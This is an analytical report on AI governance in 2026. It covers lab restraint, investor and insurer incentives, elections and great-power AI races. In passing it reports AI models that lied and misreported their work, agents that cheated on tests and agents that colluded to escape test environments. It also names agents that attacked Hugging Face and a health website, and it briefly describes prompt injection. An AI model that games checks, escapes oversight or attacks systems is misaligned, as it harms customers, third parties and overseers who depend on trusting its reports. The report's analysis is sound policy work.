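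Amodei announced Anthropic's second delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January at the earliest. No accident prompted the delay. He wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work.

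Both companies released other models in the same months. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, Gangwar (2026) says OpenAI's releases came at breakneck speed before the cancellation.

| 2026 | What the lab held back | What it released around then |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: Mythos | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training, and its largest planned run | GPT-6 Astra, in early September |
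| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |

A lab can reasonably delay its riskiest work while it sells models it has tested, so these releases don't make the restraint a sham. But the restraint never left either company without something new to sell for long. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

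### How much time the delays bought

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated with their model of AI progress that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both can be right, because six weeks may set Anthropic back a good deal in its race with OpenAI and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous AI. Anthropic's research also continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use whatever its scientists learn before then.

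The 14-day rule could do more, because Anthropic would have to wait again after each major advance. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the company's full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, compared with 126 days for a 60-day wait.

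These estimates leave out the other purpose of waiting, which is to fix security problems. Fixing 18,000 of them is useful even if it doesn't delay any capability, because someone who steals a model can ignore all of its developer's precautions.

But restraint has not made the industry slower than it was. Anthropic let in the outside evaluator METR from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the speed, a lab that stopped all work for six weeks would be back where last year's pace would have put it six weeks after restarting.

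### Customers

A company that uses an AI agent has a strong interest in its honesty, because if the agent tampers with a test so that faulty code passes, the company pays for work that hasn't been done. For a long time, customers had to rely mostly on developers' own tests to find out how often this happens. On 1 December the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker that compares models independently, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. In 25 scenarios that tempted agents to cheat, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

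Even the low rates could lead to frequent cheating. Gray Swan argues that agents meet such temptations many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent met 100 a day, each independent of the others, a 0.8% rate would give it a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day, and a 4.1% rate would give it a 98% chance.

Nobody can yet say whether customers will leave the worst models, because the tracker is only days old. Earlier sales figures are ambiguous. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock report, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, roughly 12 times as much as a year before, and cites media reports that put OpenAI's at about $10 billion. Anthropic's customers may value reliable agents, or they may just want good programming tools. In early December, AI shares fell on reports that OpenAI had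 missed its revenue targets, even though its newest model cheats least. That model came out only in November, so it had little time to attract customers.

Customers also have to decide which kind of safety they want, since a buyer worried about cheating would choose OpenAI but one worried about hackers might choose Google. Gray Swan tested how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attacks on them succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

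Customers can do much less about harm to other people. If an agent finishes its task perfectly but breaks into a stranger's computer on the way, the customer may never find out. Unlike a user who is hurt, the stranger can't respond by switching to another developer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was most exposed to AI's dangers and who was most responsible for reducing them. The experts considered users and the public most exposed, and developers and governments most responsible. They also estimated a 17% chance that, without extra precautions, competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This estimate is only informed opinion.

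### Investors

Anthropic's share price is the first public test of how investors treat a cautious lab. The company listed on 19 November at $83 a share. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

This does not show that investors were rewarding caution. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliges funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions rumours of higher revenue and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. The shares had already risen 11% on the previous trading day, before anyone had read the essay.

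The delay had also been public since 26 October, when Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that the company had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow it relative to its competitors. Anyone who disliked the delay had more than a month to take it into account before 30 November.

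The stock is also too volatile to show a modest penalty. Within its first two weeks or so, it traded as low as $73.85 and closed as high as $126. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on 30 November, so a 2% penalty would have come to $28 billion, which would alarm any board but could not be detected in price swings of this size. At most, one can conclude that a six-week delay, disclosed in advance and soon after new products, did not drive investors away, and no listed lab has yet tried giving up a year's sales.

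The prospectus did give outsiders some reason to believe Anthropic's claims. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can tell when training will really start. But it accepts that Anthropic did move something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Going public may therefore make a lab's claims about restraint more believable, even if it makes restraint harder.

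### Insurers and courts

Insurers could charge more for carelessness before a disaster happens, but many have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators to let them offer similar exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. A hospital or law firm that loses its cover has a reason to choose its AI carefully. But the lab that trained the AI pays nothing extra, and insurers have no reason to inspect risks they don't cover.

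The labs have found little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the amount was lower. OpenAI reportedly earned $300 million about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had also discussed using investors' money to settle claims. A lab that pays for its own accidents may be more careful than one with generous insurance, but only about accidents it can afford.

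In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its 2025 revenue, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. By the third quarter of 2026, the company brought in that much in about eight days. If a court takes years to reach a verdict against a fast-growing company, a penalty that would have hurt when the company broke the rules may be minor by the time the company has to pay it.

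Lawsuits have also changed how labs treat their users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and about a week later the company announced parental controls. After several families sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, it barred minors from open-ended chats that November. Character.AI and Google settled with families in January 2026 for undisclosed sums.

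In these cases the victim and the harm were known, and the companies could fix the product in weeks. No comparable payment for an escaped AI agent has become public. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so ordinary damages would have been small, and courts have not adopted Gabriel Weil's proposal to make a lab pay damages for the disaster it risked.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have also pledged precautions in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy that tied a lab's precautions to how dangerous its models had become. It promised to define each new level of danger by the time its models reached the level below it. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the company had not published all it had promised about the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied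 that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company did list the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, but it did not publish the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

Anthropic loosened the policy much further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors kept going. By June the company was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

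Other labs had already made their promises depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might follow its own rules only if others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's policy of the same month, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model passes if a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help.

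Such clauses are partly reasonable, because a lab that may relax its rules when a rival does is making much the same threat that lets labs pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the threat works in the model because each lab can see what the other is doing. Under these clauses, each lab judges for itself whether a rival has been careless, and others can then cite its relaxed rules to excuse relaxing their own. The least careful developer near the frontier could end up setting the standard for everyone. Anthropic's February policy partly guards against this by promising to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

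Written policies can still affect developers' decisions. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model with critical abilities. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might be such a model and extended its strictest monitoring to every use of it that involved tools. Sam Altman presented that month's pause in some frontier training as fulfilling an earlier commitment, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI still released Astra within about a month.

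Anthropic's latest promises don't depend on what rivals do. Their weakness is that Anthropic judges whether it has kept them. It can end the pretraining delay when it is satisfied with its own progress, and under the 14-day rule it decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

### The White House Accord

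The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is the nearest thing the industry has to a joint pledge. The companies promised four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine:

1. Controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking.
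2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They did not agree to slow down, and a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard, the accord also has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor.

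The outside auditor is the most promising part, because the other layers rely on a company's own employees and directors. But a company that picks its own auditor can pick an undemanding one, as sellers of mortgage securities could shop for favorable ratings before 2008. Labs that want evaluators can also find it hard to let them see everything. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI, because they have trade secrets to protect, have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

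Without a limit on speed, the accord would remove only part of the danger in Gan's model, even if every signatory kept it. Its one modest advantage over the labs' individual policies is that xAI and Meta have publicly accepted the same four layers as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a journalist, employee or legislator can now ask each of the four companies who its auditor is.

### Why the labs held back

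Commercial motives can explain much of the record. A model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even if its managers had cared only about sales. A lab's weights are its most valuable property, so Anthropic would have had reason to protect them from thieves even without concern for the public. The market seems able to restrain a lab when a danger to the public is also a danger to its customers or its property.

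Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is harder to explain this way. Anthropic had no accident to respond to, and it believed that waiting gave up much of its lead. It may have gained some goodwill in Washington and among businesses whose security flaws the model could have exposed, but conviction is the simpler explanation. Google released four models in about a month, which also suggests that customers and investors were not the main cause. If they had been demanding restraint from every lab, Google would probably have felt the pressure too. Of the two labs that held back, one had agents that had just attacked another company, and the other was founded by people worried about AI.

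Staff have put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatures, and both companies endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause that rival labs would join. This followed resignations, public warnings by former researchers, and disclosures that agents had worked together to escape their test environments, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Staff pressure is a kind of market pressure, since researchers are scarce and can leave. But it comes from people who know what happens inside the lab, which most customers and shareholders don't.

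Staff may not keep up this pressure. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*, employees and early investors in Anthropic can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December. Those shares would be worth about $38 billion at the price on 4 December. Until employees sell, they gain from whatever raises the share price, and afterwards they can more easily afford to resign.

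A shortage of computing power may also have made restraint easier. In the week that Altman talked about slowing down, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A lab that cannot serve all its customers loses less by delaying its next model.

The influence of possible regulation is the hardest to measure, because a lab may restrain itself to make a law unnecessary or to show that the law it wants is workable. Amodei is open about the second motive and describes Anthropic's November measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. OpenAI adopted its strictest rules after the Hugging Face attack, when it had to reassure officials as well as customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these rules slow the company's releases. If OpenAI keeps them partly for fear of a law, it may drop them once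 politicians no longer seem likely to pass one.

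## Can voters correct AI policy in time?

Labs have more reason to restrain themselves if they expect a law, and politicians are more likely to pass one if they think voters want it. Political scientists disagree about how well voters steer policy. Some find that the public pushes back when a government does too much or too little. Others find that voters mostly punish whoever is in office when life is bad, whatever the cause.

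### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat while a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that voters treat policy in the same way. Their demand for more of a policy is

*D* = *W* − *P*,

where *W* is the level they want and *P* is the level they have. Demand falls when the government does more, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much is right.

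Wlezien tested this on surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked Americans whether the country spent too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, education, health, welfare, the environment and big cities. He used their dislike of the Soviet Union to estimate how much defence they wanted. Demand for more spending fell after spending rose, both on defence and on the social programmes. Voters don't need to read budgets to respond like this. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka explain that television and newspapers give a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the whole public responds to it, not only the best informed.

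Wlezien expected public opinion to act like a thermostat only where policy is clear and people hear about it. Congress sets defence spending every year, but nobody publishes a yearly figure for how tightly the government limits AI. A voter who hears that the labs have signed a safety accord at the White House may think the government has acted and stop asking for limits, although the accord doesn't slow the labs. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, also limit the thermostat to issues that divide the parties, but worry about AI is common in both.

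### Sharks, droughts and levees

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued, more bleakly, that voters punish leaders for events that no leader caused. They estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in November 1916 because sharks had killed four people off the state's coast in July. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

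The shark result has not held up well. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks across more than a century of American elections and found no consistent effect on the vote. The evidence on droughts and floods covers many more elections, but voters who punish a president after a flood may be judging how the government handled it, which would be reasonable.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) separated the effect of a disaster on votes from the effect of the government's response. It combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in all 3,141 American counties with records of federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county. Relief was mostly direct payments after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.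 The study compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so that a county's usual loyalties or a bad year for the president's party would not distort the result.

The president's party gained votes where it had spent more on disaster relief, but on average it gained none for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

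They suggest several reasons. Relief often goes to individuals as payments, while preparedness mostly provides things everyone shares. The benefits of preparedness may arrive years later, under another president, and nobody can see the damage it prevented. The study does not establish which reason matters most. Publicity might help if voters don't notice preparedness, but it would help less if they notice it and prefer cash.

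Limits on AI resemble flood protection: when a waiting period between models prevents a catastrophe, voters see only the delay to new products and medicines. If voters punish presidents for disasters regardless of fault, presidents still have some reason to prevent them, but the reason is weak when disasters are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that limits cut the chance of an AI catastrophe during one presidential term from 4% to 1%, and that the president's party would lose ten points of the vote after a catastrophe. The party then gains an average of 0.3 points from the limits. If it loses half a point because the limits slow economic growth, it does better without them, however many people the catastrophe would hurt.

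### What Americans want from AI policy

The public has asked for prevention on AI without waiting for a catastrophe. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters in July 2023 wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The think tank behind that survey favours caution, but other pollsters have found similar majorities. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll for the Associated Press, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast.

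Meanwhile, policy moved in the opposite direction. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). By the 2026 midterm elections, a majority had wanted slower AI development for more than three years without getting it.

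The polls give politicians a general direction but little guidance on specific policies. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Respondents to the Fox News poll split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. About four in ten adults in the Associated Press poll trusted neither party on AI, so they had no obvious way to vote for a change.

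How much voters say they care about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. When Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked about 16 issues one at a time, 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked 11th, while the economy ranked first with 84%. But when a New York Times/Siena poll asked for the single most important issue, fewer than 1% chose AI and data centres, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The second question is the better guide to how many people would change sides over AI, because voters who care about many issues still have only one vote in each race.

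Data centres illustrate the problem Downs described, that a voter has to accept a party's whole package of policies. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet most still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the spring, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had expected AI and data centres to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

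### What money bought in the midterms

Two political networks with money from the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives their spending and results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided when it appeared:

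| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Both networks spent mostly on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept concluded that the industry had pulled back once it saw how voters felt.

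The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Because the larger spender lost, his defeat is a less clear warning to other legislators. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

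In November, Public First helped Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written California's and Colorado's AI laws, win seats in the House of Representatives. In South Carolina, the industry's side spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (2026) that Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio also won after campaigning against data centres.

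These results are hard to attribute to AI. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in an election that voters treated as a judgment on Trump, the economy and the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). Democrats who are keener on AI regulation will now run Congress, partly because petrol was expensive. If petrol had been cheaper, voters with the same opinions about AI might have elected a Republican majority. This resembles the accidental outcomes that Achen and Bartels describe, although Trump did start the war with Iran that raised the price.

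Leading the Future may also get what it wants without a majority. A bill to regulate AI must pass the House, get 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president, so 41 senators can block it. But spending money on politicians doesn't guarantee their loyalty. The network spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

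### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's language changed more than his position between September and November. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump told reporters "We can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The next day, in posts quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" to help the technology grow, but gave few details about what it would do, according to Salon's *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now* (2026).

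On 6 November, three days after the midterms, Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on them, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he thought people exaggerated the risk. As an example of how the government could manage it, he said the Justice Department had told the head of a large AI company, whom he would not name, to get ready for jail, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). Such a private threat fits his September view that a strong president is enough of a guardrail, but it is far from the law that Amodei wants.

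Accidents alone didn't change Trump's mind. He called the danger a hoax two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the week that Australia revealed an OpenAI agent had hacked a public health website, he rejected a proposed global agreement on AI as a "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). The incidents may have helped bring about the White House accord, which Basu describes as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

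Polls didn't change Trump's position much before the election either. His own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned Republican candidates in September that unqualified support for data centres was a losing position, and Trump went on praising data centres that same week. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), he blamed the defeat on unpopular candidates, the war, petrol prices and dislike of Israel, but not on AI.

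Lobbyists and advisers pressed Trump both for and against AI regulation. The Irish Times reports that conservatives who oppose his policy blame the influence of David Sacks and Jensen Huang, or his fear that a slowdown would hurt the economy. One campaigner for safeguards said Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was encouraging Trump to adopt some, and other activists told Trump that an AI attack on the financial system could wipe out his family's fortune. Investors gave him a reason to resist regulation. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, as the election result added to fears of tighter rules, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

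Trump most likely made his November remarks because Democrats had just won control of Congress and he would need them to pass any legislation. If so, the election changed whom he had to bargain with, but it didn't persuade him that AI was dangerous.

Republicans who were running for office moved earlier and further. Mike Rogers, Trump's choice for Senate in Michigan, said in September that the country must slow AI development, and backed a one-year halt to new data centres in his state. In Texas, Ken Paxton promised to make AI companies liable for breaches of child safety. Downs's model would predict this, since candidates in close races have the most to gain from moving towards the voters, whereas Trump cannot run for president again.

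### Model generations between elections

Americans elect a new House every two years. If a lab needs three to six months to train a successor to its best model, as Beren estimates, it can produce four to eight generations of models between elections.

The attack on Hugging Face happened at a good time for voters to respond, less than four months before an election. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and OpenAI has released four more models since the attack. After a similar accident in December 2026, voters would have to wait 23 months for the next congressional election. If Trump vetoes a law and Congress lacks the two-thirds majority to override him, the law's supporters must wait for a new president in January 2029, which would be 30 months, or five to ten model generations, after the attack.

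Defenders of electoral correction reply that politicians respond to voters before election day. Wlezien and Soroka cite a large body of research, most of it American, showing that policy corresponds to public opinion. Politicians who want to keep their seats also have a strong reason to anticipate what voters will do. Rogers and Paxton changed their positions weeks before anyone could vote against them. States can also act while Congress is stuck, and their legislatures have considered more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute.

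Data centres are the best case for the argument that voters can correct AI policy in time. According to Pew Research Center, 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, and 8% like such leaders. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Voters know which officials approved a data centre, and they can object before anyone builds it.

Local votes are a clumsy way to make AI safer, though. They treat careful and careless labs alike, and some measures only require extra approval or change zoning rules. Companies can also build elsewhere, as Google plans to do with a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Nobody votes on whether a lab may use its newest model to build the next one, and most people would not know if it did.

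A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would give voters a better chance to act. With a 90-day wait after each round, even a very fast lab could complete only about eight rounds of self-improvement between congressional elections.

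## Can rival states correct a military AI race?

A waiting period for new models binds only the labs of the country that adopts it. Citizens of one country can't vote out or sue another country's government, so if the United States and China race to build military AI, any correction has to come from the rivals themselves. They might stop because the cost grows too high, negotiate an agreement, or threaten each other into restraint.

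### When an arms race settles

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, spent much of his later life looking for mathematical laws of war. His *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), which appeared after his death, describes two states with quantities of arms *x* and *y* that change at these rates:

change in *x* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

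change in *y* = *l* × *x* − *b* × *y* + *h*

*k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The grievances *g* and *h* make each state arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Arms levels stabilise if *a* × *b* is greater than *k* × *l*, and otherwise they keep growing.

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.5. If *k* and *l* are both 0.3, the products are 0.25 and 0.09, and the race settles. When State A adds one unit of arms for good, State B eventually adds 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, in response. State A answers that with 0.36, and each later response is smaller. If *k* and *l* are both 0.6, their product is 0.36 and the responses grow, from 1.2 to 1.44 to 1.73. The table shows each side's arms if both start with 10 and both grievances are 10:

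| Year | Reactions of 0.3 | Reactions of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 199 |
| 20 | 49 | 713 |

One state that reacts weakly can be enough to keep the race from escalating without limit. If State A reacts at 0.6 and State B at 0.3, the product is 0.18 and the race settles, but at much higher levels, 157 for State A and 114 for State B.

Richardson found that the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, grew between 1909 and 1913 almost exactly as his equations predicted. The equations fit American and Soviet spending in the Cold War less well, because each country's budget often followed its own previous year's budget more closely than its rival's.

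AI weakens the restraint that cost places on an arms race. A warship earns no revenue, but a lab can sell the model that an army also uses, so sales cover part of the cost of the race. If that halved the restraint terms *a* and *b* to 0.25, their product would fall to about 0.06, and the race that levelled off in the example would escalate without limit. Fear of losing control of its own AI strengthens a state's restraint, because the state sees each further advance as a greater risk to itself.

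### Arming out of fear

Richardson's states react mechanically, but in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained why sensible leaders who only want to be safe may behave in much the same way. A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis thought this was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a peaceful state then can't protect itself without looking dangerous. A mistaken belief that attacking is easier can have the same effect. In 1914 many generals thought that whoever attacked first would win, and this hurried them into a war that turned out to favour defenders.

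Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds security flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can help its owner repair them or break in through them. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether it is running a chatbot or training a weapon.

It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Robin Hanson expects that victims will be able to buy the same skills as attackers. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers keep the advantage against power grids and water systems, because the operators of these systems can take years to install fixes.

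### Bargains that nobody can guarantee

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war 60% of the time, and each state would lose 10 by fighting. State A then expects 50 from a war and State B expects 30, so both prefer any deal that gives State A between 50 and 70.

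Fearon thought that rational states miss such deals mainly because they have private information about their own strength and a motive to bluff, and because they cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose everyone knows that State A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. State A will then refuse anything below 80, leaving State B at most 20, but State B can expect 30 if it attacks now. State A would gladly promise to keep its demands moderate, but nobody could hold it to that, so State B attacks unless State A concedes enough beforehand to make up the difference.

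State B has a reason to attack when the shift in power, here 30, is larger than the combined cost of war, here 20. If State A's chance of winning rose only to 75%, State B could still hope for 35 and would have no reason to attack.

AI makes both problems worse. Labs keep their best models secret for months, and a state that demonstrates a new hacking method to prove its strength lets its rival fix the flaw it exploits. A lab whose AI builds better successors could shift the balance of power within months. Slower development would therefore make a preventive war less likely, even if the balance eventually shifted just as far. However, nuclear weapons have made war between great powers so destructive that only an enormous shift could justify one, such as an AI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces.

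### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see a source of stability in the threat of preventive attack. They think it already restrains the race, and they call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that builds a vastly more powerful AI endangers its rivals. If it keeps control of the AI it can dominate them, and if it loses control nobody is safe.
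2. The rivals will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. Spies can read a lab's messages, and insiders or hackers can quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, the rivals can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or as a last resort bomb it.
4. The builder cannot prevent this. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and burying them could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
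5. Each state expects its project to fail, so none makes a serious bid for dominance.

If this is right, the race corrects itself without a treaty, because a state that seeks dominance suffers for it before the harm becomes irreversible. Hendrycks and his colleagues would still add some deliberate measures to support this arrangement. States would make clear which acts of sabotage they consider more serious, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They might also let AI inspectors into each other's data centres to report only whether a project broke the rules. Hendrycks and his colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

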